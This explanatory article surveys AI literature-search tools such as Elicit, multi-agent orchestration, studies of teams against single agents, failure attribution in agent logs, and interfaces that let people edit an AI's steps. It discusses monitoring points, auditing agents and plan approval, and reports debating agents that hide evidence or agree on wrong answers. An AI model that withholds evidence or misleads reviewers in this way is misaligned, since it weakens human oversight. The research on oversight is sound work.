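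Users can easily check extractions because they already have the paper, and extraction has done fairly well in outside tests. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with a person on 20 randomised trials. Elicit's entries contradicted the person's in only 4.3% of cases, but a further 45.7% matched only in part. For treatment effects, which reviewers care about most, 95% were partial matches. Elicit also cites a check by the German consultancy VDI/VDE that found 9 errors in 1,511 extractions.

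### Papers that never enter the trace

The search is harder to check. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit in February and March 2025 on the questions from four completed reviews, which covered vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit selected 500 candidate papers and screened them against criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review. On average, it found 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches.

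The reviewers had an advantage here because the list of relevant studies was made up of those they had found plus any that Elicit added. Another comparison in the study favours Elicit, because it counts Elicit's papers after screening and the reviewers' records before screening. Of the papers Elicit accepted, 41.8% were relevant, compared with 7.55% of the records from the original searches.

The four reviews had 206 relevant studies in total. Elicit accepted 81, retrieved another 34 but rejected them in screening, and never retrieved the remaining 91. It listed the 34 with reasons, such as uncertainty about the participants' ages, so a careful user could have put them back. The other 91 appeared nowhere in the trace, so a user who read all of it and corrected every wrong rejection would have ended up with only 115 of the 206 studies, or 56%.

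Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit was searching, contained 76 of the 91 missing papers. Elicit left those 76 out when it chose its 500 candidates, a stage that Lau and Golder found less transparent and less reproducible than a conventional database search.

The researchers could catch some mistakes because Elicit publishes its scores and criteria. In the physical activity review, Elicit accepted nine studies from before 2015 even though the researchers had told it to include only later ones. Writing a criterion into a step therefore does not guarantee that the step will apply it. Elicit also treated two copies of one paper as different studies, scored them 4.1 and 4.8, and so excluded the first and included the second. In the breast reconstruction review, it rejected one paper with a score of 4.8 and accepted several others with the same score.

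Elicit reports far better results for its 2026 version. In the company's test on 888 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, a single search retrieved 95% of the studies the reviewers included. Lau and Golder's counts give 53%, or 63% for their two Cochrane reviews. Elicit changed its product between the two tests and now starts with twice as many candidates, so both results could be accurate. Recall also varies a lot with the test. Elicit's own *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) reports that on BioASQ, a benchmark of biomedical questions, Elicit found 60.3% of the relevant papers in its first 50 results, compared with 40.3% for the next-best search engine. The 95% figure needs an outside test before anyone relies on a single search to find nearly all the relevant studies.

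The same question can also return different papers on different days. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on these tools, Elicit's results have varied across repeated searches. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) found the same instability in four widely available AI tools over 16 runs. Translating the questions into keyword queries, which specify the words a paper must contain, gave more references that could be checked, but the set of papers still changed from one run to the next. Checking every reference on a list therefore doesn't establish that the list is stable or complete.

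To notice a missing paper, a user needs a source outside the trace, such as another search or a set of studies they already know should turn up. Elicit acknowledges that its semantic search, which matches papers by meaning, is less transparent and reproducible than a keyword search, and now lets users run both and compare the results. Elicit, in turn, found 11 relevant studies that the original reviewers had missed, and Lau and Golder recommend using it as a supplement to conventional searching. In November 2026, the librarian Aaron Tay wrote in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?* that it was an open question whether AI search tools could ever be more than a supplementary method for systematic reviews, even if they disclosed everything they did.

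## What changes when specialised models share the work?

In Ought's programs, ordinary code controlled what information each model received. In newer designs, a model often controls this, and the parts may come from different companies. Advocates claim that specialised models working together do better than one general model, and that when the work goes wrong, people can find and replace the part responsible. Researchers have tested versions of both claims since 2025, though mostly on teams made up of copies of one general model.

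### Routers, judges and orchestrators

A router might send the question about iron supplements unchanged to a model trained on medical text. The user gets a record of which model answered, but still cannot see how it produced the answer.

A judge scores answers on one quality, such as legality. Developers can use the scores to find out in advance which models a router should favour, or to choose among several finished answers.

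An orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to different models and combines the results. For the iron question, it might have one model search for trials, another assess them for bias and a third check the dose. Of these components, only an orchestrator produces steps that a user could correct, because the subtasks and their results pass between models as readable messages. But if one model makes a mistake, another may use it as input.

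### Expert orchestration

Quirke and colleagues want to combine all three. Their position paper, written mostly by people at the routing company Martian, draws most of its evidence on performance from other groups' work.

They argue that no single model can be best at everything, and that fixing a general model in one area often makes it worse in another. They compare relying on a general model to having a general practitioner perform brain surgery. A specialised model should be easier to fix, since it has a narrower range of inputs to test and clearer right answers.

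In this design, a user says which qualities matter for a request. Someone about to take legal action, for instance, could put legal soundness first. The router combines these preferences with the judges' scores and each model's price and speed. For a complex request, one model writes a plan, "supervisor" models review it, another model estimates its cost, and specialists carry it out.

Some evidence supports routing. CARROT predicts the cost and quality of each model's answer from the query alone. FrugalGPT instead runs models one at a time and stops at the first answer that a judge scores above a threshold. Quirke and colleagues report that FrugalGPT cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. They also cite experiments showing that this kind of router is only as good as its judge. If the judge scores confident prose above accurate prose, the router will favour confident answers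 for every user, and users will see only a good score.

None of this tests what happens when models divide a task, because a router only passes on the question, but the paper's safety claims depend on that division. It says splitting up a request creates "natural monitoring points", reduces how much any one model controls, and lets operators replace models they don't trust. It offers no measurements to support these claims.

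It also gives users coarser control than the kind described so far. Asking for legally sound answers changes which model does the work, but it doesn't let the man with the iron question exclude one trial.

Quirke and colleagues discuss several objections, including that extra models add delay and cost, and that a few companies could control the orchestration. They also consider the view that general models with tools are good enough for most purposes, and reply that specialised models consistently do better in high-stakes fields.

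### Services, agencies and institutions

The idea has older versions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler argued that AI could reach superhuman ability as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task, without any single agent pursuing long-term goals. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapted it to language models: some models propose competing plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and separate systems carry it out within a budget.

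The usual reply is that general agents will outcompete sets of tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent can act without waiting for a person, and it can learn faster by choosing which data to gather and which calculations to run. The argument also partly applies within a team of models, because an orchestrator that plans, delegates and revises is itself a general agent, even if all its workers are narrow.

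In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) use an example from the history of science to argue for teams of AI models. For decades most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and in 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial hypothesis, which turned out to be correct. A more uniform community might have dropped it. The two philosophers want AI systems organised like juries, like laboratories with a principal investigator, or like whole scientific communities in which separate groups try to replicate each other's results.

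They argue that a single model told to play devil's advocate doesn't count as a team or provide an independent check, because its criticism will also lack whatever its training left out. They think giving copies of a model different roles helps more, but that models with different training data or architectures are the least likely to make the same mistakes.

Singer and Garzino Demo also respond to the complaint that AI reasoning is opaque. They argue that scientists can't reliably report how they reached their conclusions either, and that explanations are useful because colleagues can assess them. A transcript of models arguing would serve that purpose. This is a reasonable account of what a reader needs to judge a conclusion. But a transcript can be persuasive without showing how the models actually reached their answer, so changing a step in it might not change the answer.

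Their argument relies on studies of human groups and on mathematical models. They expect coordination overhead to be manageable for AI, and often negligible. Other researchers have now measured this overhead.

### Teams against single agents at equal cost

Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make about ten model calls. If they beat a single call, the gain may come from the discussion or from the extra computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, cites an earlier study by Choi and colleagues that illustrates this. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, one run of a model scored 67.0%, five agents debating scored 71.5%, and a majority vote of five separate answers, with no discussion, scored 74.7%.

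Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. In comparisons that tested teams of models against both a single run and a single model allowed several answers, teams beat the single run 123 times. In 53 of those cases, they did not beat the model allowed several answers. Against baselines with repeated answers or matched resources, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this isn't an estimate of how often teams help in general.

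Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a larger experiment on tasks that require an agent to use tools and react to the results. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget, and tried four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised teams have an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks it.
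- Decentralised teams debate among themselves.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but the workers can also message each other.

The table gives average success rates over eight or nine models, with the relative change from the single agent.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
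| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%, but finance and Minecraft came out very differently, and the records of the runs suggest why. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the item. A centralised team had one agent handle the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. In finance, the work divided into separate jobs, so one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations.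 A single agent had to do these jobs in sequence and never got very deep into any of them.

Teams also tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, although office tasks are an exception in the table. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If the threshold is still the same, newer models will exceed it on more tasks. The smaller differences for software and command-line work mean little, since each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

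Teams whose members communicated took between 26 and 44 turns per task on average, compared with 7 for a single agent. If the total amount of reasoning is fixed, each turn gets less of it.

The main limitation for expert orchestration is that each team in the main comparison consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment tests dividing the work, not expertise. Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixtures of models on web research. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower on average than centralised teams using only the stronger model. Mixtures that debated did 2 points better, mostly because of their strongest member. Using the stronger models as workers was more effective than using one as the orchestrator. But these were all general models of differing ability, and a mixture of specialists could do better.

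### What a handover loses

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect teams to do worse. Let *C* be everything a single agent can read, *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*, and *Y* the correct answer. Since the team derives *M* from *C* alone, *M* can't contain any information about *Y* that *C* lacks:

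*I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)*

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a search model reads a trial report and passes the next model a two-line summary, the summary can't contain more information about the trial than the report does, so an ideal reader would always prefer the report.

Real models can miss relevant information in a long or noisy text, so Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would catch up when the text was hard to use. They compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts, and gave each side the same number of "thinking tokens", the word fragments a model writes while reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design 38.8%. With 10,000, the scores were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did clearly better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

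When 30% of the text was replaced with random tokens, the single agent still did better than the team. At 70%, a team that worked through the question in sequence was clearly better. The single agent stayed ahead however many irrelevant sentences were added. A team seems to help when the text is actively misleading, but extra length alone may not be enough.

The theory assumes that the available information is fixed, which probably explains why it doesn't contradict the result in finance. The agents there fetched different documents, so the team could read some that the single agent never opened.

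### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors grow as agents pass work to each other. They report an amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. The factor estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.7% for centralised teams and 53.4% for single agents. After accounting for other features of a team, such as its efficiency, the researchers found that the amplification factor had no significant effect on success.

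The designs differ more in the kinds of errors they make. Centralised teams, which rely on an orchestrator, lost track of facts established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with baseline rates of 15.8% to 25.2%. Hybrid teams, whose workers talk to each other as well as to the orchestrator, had the most trouble with coordination. They misread messages, duplicated assignments or lost track of each other's progress in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams, so the extra communication brought back some of the confusion that the orchestrator had removed.

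To sort these errors, Kim and colleagues drew on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. This list helps a designer reviewing many runs, but a user with one bad answer needs to know where that run went wrong.

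### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a run to fail, and at which step. Most later work follows the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). An agent's mistake at a given step is a decisive error if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

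Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and their runs lasted at most ten steps. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that browses the web and reads files, and its runs lasted up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per run. On their first pass, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

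The researchers then asked GPT-4o to do the same job. It was better at naming the right agent when it read the whole log at once, which it did correctly 53.5% of the time. Going through the log one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake worked better for finding the right step, with 14.2% accuracy. On the longest logs, accuracy at naming the step fell almost to zero.

Newer models are much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several on part of the same data in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The comparison below is rough because the test sets differ, and the GPT-4o rows average runs with and without access to the correct answer.

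| | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

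On long logs, the best model identifies the right agent about 80% of the time, but every model finds the right step less than 40% of the time. The 2026 scores for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably had only 28 such logs, and the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 at finding the step is one log.

Special-purpose methods add a little more. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces which steps used information from which earlier ones, picks out at most four that may have caused the failure, and has a model assess whether repairing each would have made the run succeed. The paper reports that this method identifies the faulty step better than the previous best method, by 3.45 points on long logs and 4.40 on short ones.

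A model's internal activations may also contain information that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models. Using activations from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of short logs. When asked directly, the same model found it in 14.3% at best. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled failures, so some of the difference may come from regularities in the dataset.

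These results support auditing more strongly as a way to find an unreliable model than as a way to correct a particular answer. An operator who wants to replace an unreliable model needs to know which agent fails most often, and even GPT-4o's methods got that right for Magentic-One when Zhang and colleagues added up their answers over many runs. A user who wants to correct a particular answer needs to know which step went wrong. An approximate location may be enough if the user is willing to read the surrounding steps, but GPT-4o's best method came within five steps of the error only 43% of the time. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found many cases in the long logs where a small model's predicted step was more than 30 steps from the true one.

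GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on short logs fell from 25.5% to 15.3% when the model wasn't given the correct answer, which users don't have either. All these tests also begin with a run already known to have failed.

### When a complete log doesn't settle it

Better models will probably keep raising these scores, but some of the difficulty doesn't come from poor reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that a complete trace can still fit several explanations of the failure.

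Suppose an orchestrator asks for trials of iron supplements in adults, without mentioning that the user is a man in his sixties. The search model returns a trial in pregnant women, and the summarising model relies on it. A more specific request, a more careful search or a more attentive summary would each have prevented the mistake. Under the rule in Who&When, the orchestrator is at fault because its error came first, but someone deciding which model to replace might reasonably disagree. Liao and colleagues had to add rules for cases like this, including one for choosing between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. Such rules are conventions about responsibility, so nobody can determine the right one by reading the log more closely.

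Independent errors cause a different problem. The search model might pick the wrong trial and a later model might convert the dose incorrectly, with either mistake alone enough to spoil the answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that everything after the corrected step also goes right, so the search error counts as decisive. Liao and colleagues let the run continue from the correction, so fixing either mistake still leaves the other, and the run has no decisive error. The experts who labelled Who&When judged what would have happened without rerunning anything.

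A handover can also fail because an agent leaves something out. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which had to choose among four candidates. Every copy saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate, and two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After debating, the five copies did so only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five mentioned all their additional evidence in only 6% of cases. Stronger models may well share more. But when they don't, the log of the debate can consist entirely of true statements and sensible arguments, and the user has to correct an omission that the log doesn't show. The papers that Elicit never retrieved present the same difficulty.

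Finally, models can agree on a mistake. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of the same Llama model debated multiple-choice exam questions, and on 16.4% of them all five ended up choosing the same wrong answer. When five copies answered separately, this happened on only 2.4% of the questions. A reader who trusts unanimous answers would therefore have been misled almost seven times as often by the debate.

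Independent errors matter for judges too. Quirke and colleagues appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups whose members are each right more often than not. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time. If all five err on the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the four extra judges make the verdict look better supported without making it more accurate. Singer and Garzino Demo expect models from different companies to share fewer errors than copies of one model, but those models may have learned from much of the same text. To measure the overlap, an operator has to check how often the judges are wrong together on questions with known answers.

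## How do interfaces let people see and change the steps?

Once a user finds a faulty step, they need a way to change it, and the system has to determine what else should change. Depending on the interface, the user might edit an assumption, the plan, a step's output or the code that produced it. Interfaces also differ in what they rerun after an edit, and this affects which edits people are willing to make.

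### One wrong tax rate

Suppose two business partners ask an agent how much each will take home this year. The agent builds this spreadsheet using a tax rate of 20%, but the correct rate is 25%.

| Cell | Contents | At 20% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Revenue | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B2 | Costs | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| B3 | Tax rate (assumed) | 20% | 25% |
| B4 | Profit = B1 − B2 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
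| B5 | Profit margin = B4 / B1 | 40% | 40% |
| B6 | Tax = B4 × B3 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| B7 | Profit after tax = B4 − B6 | 32,000 | 30,000 |
| B8 | Each partner's share = B7 / 2 | 16,000 | 15,000 |

Correcting the rate changes three later cells: the tax, the profit after tax and each partner's share. The program finds them using a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each cell to every cell that uses its result. After an edit, the program follows the arrows from the edited cell and recalculates every cell it reaches. No arrow leads from the tax rate to the profit or the margin, so they don't change.

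A spreadsheet program can safely recalculate everything, because the same formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A language model is slower and may answer differently the second time, so an unnecessary rerun can replace work the user has already checked. Suppose a user corrects the third step of a 40-step trace, only three later steps depend on it, and each step takes 15 seconds to read. If the system regenerates every later step, the user has 37 new steps to read, which takes over nine minutes. If it regenerates only the three dependent steps, reading them takes 45 seconds.

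The partners could also type 10,000 over the tax formula. That fixes this year's shares, but the sheet still gives the rate as 20%, and the tax will no longer change if the profit does. If they instead rewrite the formula to multiply profit by 0.25, the tax will change with the profit, but the sheet will still give the rate as 20%. Recalculation only updates the steps after an edit, so it never corrects an earlier assumption. The partners could also change the plan, such as by setting aside money for equipment before they split the profit.

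A system can limit its reruns only if it has a record of which steps depend on which, and a chain of thought doesn't provide one. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns a chain of thought into a graph, but for an ordinary chain it only links each step to the next. Users can "prune" a bad step, which deletes everything reachable from it. If a model had worked through the partners' sheet from top to bottom, pruning the tax rate would also delete the profit and the margin.

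### Editing what passes between steps

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) presented an early interface for editing a program of model calls. Every step used the same model, Google's LaMDA. In the paper's main example, a user wants to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentations into a friendly review with suggestions. One step splits the feedback into three problems, such as too much text on the slides. Another suggests improvements for each problem separately, and the last combines everything into a paragraph.

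Users see the chain as a flow chart and can open any step. They can make three kinds of change, which reach different distances:

- Rewording a step's instructions leaves the other steps as they are.
- Editing a result, for instance by deleting a weak suggestion, changes the input to every step that uses it.
- Adding, removing or reconnecting steps rebuilds the whole chain and resets its default instructions.

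The suggestions for each problem come from separate calls, so a user can rerun one set without changing the others. Participants in the study liked being able to keep an intermediate result while they worked on the next step. One participant tried to do the same job in a single text box by stacking the problems and suggestions in one long prompt, but became "very nervous to edit anything" because they couldn't tell how a change would affect the end result.

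### Editing assumptions

Kazemitabaar and colleagues designed two interfaces for data analysis, both using GPT-4 Turbo. Phasewise covers the whole task at three levels of detail: assumptions about each relevant data column, then a plan, then code. Users can edit each level before moving on to the next. Stepwise divides the task into smaller goals and shows the assumptions and code for one goal at a time.

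One test task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. The model tended to overlook that Nivea has several sub-brands. In Phasewise, a user could add this to the assumptions about the brand column before the model wrote any code. In Stepwise, they could add it at the goal where the model picked out Nivea's products.

When a user edits an earlier part, both systems keep the old version in a separate branch and regenerate everything below the edit in a new one, without any corrections the user had already made there. Participants who noticed this began to avoid editing the early parts, even when that was the natural place to fix the problem. One wanted the system to just highlight whatever the edit had made invalid. Edits also didn't update the parts above them, so someone who corrected the code still saw the old assumption, such as the partners' 20%, above it.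 Sometimes the model's code also didn't seem to reflect an edited assumption, which a dependency graph can't prevent.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a tool that helps people make decisions based on a long report and lets them switch each assumption on or off. The tool looks for evidence in the report for and against each assumption, and turns off those that the report contradicts or barely supports. Later steps use only the assumptions that are on. In the paper's example, a student choosing a career turns an assumption about how quickly people can acquire technical skills back on because he wants it to reflect his own situation. Flipping a switch takes less effort than rewriting an assumption, but users who skip the list accept the tool's selection without checking it.

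### Editing a formula

Eight people tested an early, simpler version of PISTA, the spreadsheet agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They could correct one step in words, and the agent carried the change through to later steps. All eight found this useful, but five were reluctant to use it because they couldn't predict what would happen in the later steps. They also had no way to go back.

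PISTA therefore keeps the original. If an edit changes data or logic that later steps depend on, PISTA opens a new branch and regenerates all the steps that follow. The user can switch between the two versions to compare them, so it's safe to experiment. But users have more to reread than they would with a full dependency graph, because PISTA also regenerates later steps that the edit doesn't affect. In the partners' sheet, an edit to the tax rate would make PISTA redo the profit margin if that step came later.

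For each step, PISTA shows what the agent did and why, along with the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. A formula that fills 500 cells appears once instead of as 500 highlighted changes. Users can ask questions about the step or choose from suggested edits. Before the run starts, PISTA also lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values.

### Editing the reasoning itself

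*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets users edit a model's chain of thought. Hippo uses DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning text anyone running it can read. A second model, GPT-4o, sorts this text into topics and subtopics, which Hippo displays as a tree. If someone asks where to go for spring break, one part of the tree might cover beaches and another the budget. Users can edit, delete or regenerate any part, or add new ones. GPT-4o also flags places where the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as how much they can spend, and Hippo pauses there to prompt the user for it.

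The tree groups related topics but doesn't show which conclusions depend on which. When the user finishes editing, Hippo puts the edited text where R1's own reasoning would normally go, and R1 writes a new answer. Hippo then highlights the parts of the tree that match each sentence of the answer. Pang and colleagues caution that Hippo matches passages to sentences by meaning, so a highlighted passage may not be what led R1 to write the sentence.

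This design requires access to the original reasoning, which many commercial models don't provide. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the original reasoning and showed users a model-written summary. Editing that summary would leave the reasoning unchanged. Chang and colleagues describe models' internal reasoning as typically inaccessible and immutable, so Criticality has the model produce a separate set of steps for the user to edit. Hippo also shows summaries, but only when a user collapses part of the tree.

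### What the studies measured

In each of these studies, participants used both the new interface and a simpler one. The ratings are out of seven.

| System | People | Compared with | Measured result | Reported control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chains | 20 | One text box, same model | Two raters preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time | 6.2 against 4.5 |
| Phasewise and Stepwise | 18 | Chat | No significant difference in time or hints needed | Higher with both |
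| Hippo | 16 | Editable plain text of the reasoning | None | 5.75 against 4.19 |
| PISTA | 16 | Same agent without PISTA's features | 53% of subtasks completed, against 50% | Higher |

People felt more in control in all four studies, but the results clearly improved only in AI Chains. The raters in that study didn't know which interface had produced which result, which makes the finding more convincing. However, Wu and colleagues had designed the chains themselves, so the improvement probably came partly from being given a good division of the task and partly from being able to edit it. Half of the participants made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris, using a chain that suggested situations, wrote English sentences for each and then translated them. With the single text box, four of these ten people used the model only to translate, although the default prompts showed that it could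 write the sentences too. Participants using a chain were also less likely to rerun the model without changing anything (36% of the time, compared with 51% with the text box), and more likely to refine its output than to discard it or write their own.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues made sure that participants would have something to correct by using tasks that each contained two problems and that the model failed in all ten trial runs on every system. When participants said they had finished but a problem remained, the experimenter gave a hint. This happened in 31 of 108 attempts: 13 with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. Participants received fewer hints with the new interfaces, but with 18 people the difference could easily be due to chance. The hints also make the success rates hard to interpret, because with their help people completed all but seven attempts. Attempts took an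 average of about nine minutes with chat, ten with Stepwise and eleven with Phasewise, but participants were thinking aloud, which makes the timing less reliable.

Hippo's participants considered personal dilemmas with no correct answer, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money, so their answers couldn't be scored. People reported being more aware of the model's assumptions with Hippo than with plain text, but they weren't significantly more satisfied with its answers or more likely to want to use it. They could edit the plain text too, but only four of the 16 typed their own views or experiences into it, and one said they knew they could edit but not where to start. With Hippo, everyone answered the questions it paused to ask, but people rarely edited the tree unprompted while it was growing. Asking a specific question may do more to get people to contribute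 than making every sentence editable.

PISTA's participants left nearly half of the subtasks unfinished with either version. They identified slightly more problems when using PISTA (2.12 per session, against 1.75), but this count includes problems PISTA itself pointed out. The clearest improvement was in understanding, as people gave richer explanations of what the agent had done and why after using PISTA. But one participant said they trusted PISTA more, so they didn't feel the need to check as thoroughly. A greater sense of control could therefore make people miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

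With only 16 to 20 participants, these studies could have missed a moderate benefit to performance, so their null results don't show that the interfaces have no effect. Feeling in control also matters apart from performance, since people are more likely to keep using a tool they feel they can direct. But the argument that these interfaces improve oversight depends on people correcting more errors, and the studies provide little evidence that they do.

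### Reading, waiting and being asked

Users have to read the steps, and many don't want to. Before the Hippo study, 11 of its 16 participants rarely or never looked at the reasoning models showed them. Hippo lets people collapse parts of a long tree, but no participants did so while the tree was growing, partly because they wanted to see everything. One participant suggested showing the main topics first and letting users open the ones that interest them.

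More structure can also make a system harder to understand. Nine of the 20 people who used AI Chains found it more complex and harder to learn than the text box, and four had trouble seeing how a change to one entry would affect the final result. Phasewise gave people an overview of the whole task, but they found the amount of information significantly more overwhelming than in the chat. Stepwise showed less at once, and four participants complained that they couldn't see what was coming next.

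Pauses take up users' attention as well as their time. An early version of Hippo asked for confirmation at every part of the tree, which was too demanding. The later version asks only at flagged places and skips questions that closely resemble earlier ones. Even so, one participant took the repeated requests as a sign that the model wasn't very good. A neuroscientist who tried Hippo on a question about memory didn't feel like giving input when it paused on a point that hadn't confused them. They also wanted to skip the remaining reasoning once they felt they had their answer. PISTA's early testers found very small steps tedious to go through and large ones hard to check. PISTA therefore pauses only when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps.

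When a system stops early, people also have to decide before they know what their choices will lead to. Several participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study preferred to see a result first and then correct it. The researchers suggest that a system could attempt the whole task first, then offer plenty of places to intervene. This would avoid many interruptions, but the user would have to work backwards from the finished result to find a faulty assumption.

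### What products allow in late 2026

Widely used research tools let users change the plan before the work begins. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* (current in late November 2026) explains that ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which users can review and modify. They can also restrict the search to particular websites. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a similar stage, where users can press "Edit plan" before "Start research". Users then describe the change they want in words, according to Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*.

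An edit at this stage takes little computation because there are no results to recompute. The man asking about iron supplements could tell the tool to use only randomised trials in older men. But he can't yet object to a particular study, because the tool hasn't found any.

ChatGPT also lets users follow the research while it runs and interrupt it to change its focus or sources. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that users could add context to long-running queries without restarting or losing progress, as TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* reported. The user describes the change in words, and ChatGPT works out which parts of the research it affects. Users don't get a dependency graph to check whether it has redone the right parts. The finished report includes citations and a history of how the research progressed, which users can check for problems.

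Coding agents have a similar stage for approving a plan. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves the plan. xAI recommends this for unclear requirements and major restructuring, but not for renaming things or fixing obvious bugs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has a plan mode, along with a default mode for people who want to review every action and a mode that accepts file edits automatically.

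The right number of approvals depends partly on how much an engineer trusts the agent. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a developer says they normally give the agent every permission and watch it work. Early versions of plan mode ignored those permissions and kept prompting for approval, which annoyed the developer so much that they never really used the mode.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the engineer revises and approves a plan, and the agent then makes all the edits without asking about each one. In its training material, Anthropic expects this to become the default for routine work once a team has good tests and safeguards. Engineers would then spend less time watching individual actions and more time reviewing finished work after long autonomous sessions. They may not notice a bad assumption that wasn't in the plan until the agent has written a lot of code that depends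 on it.

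## Do users' corrections produce better results?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people, far more than the interface studies did. Each person did six everyday tasks with an AI agent, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation.

The researchers independently varied whether people could edit the plan before it ran and whether they could step in while it ran, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. People who could step in saw each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, give feedback in words or specify a different action. The table shows how often the job ended correctly.

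| Job | Problem | No control | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
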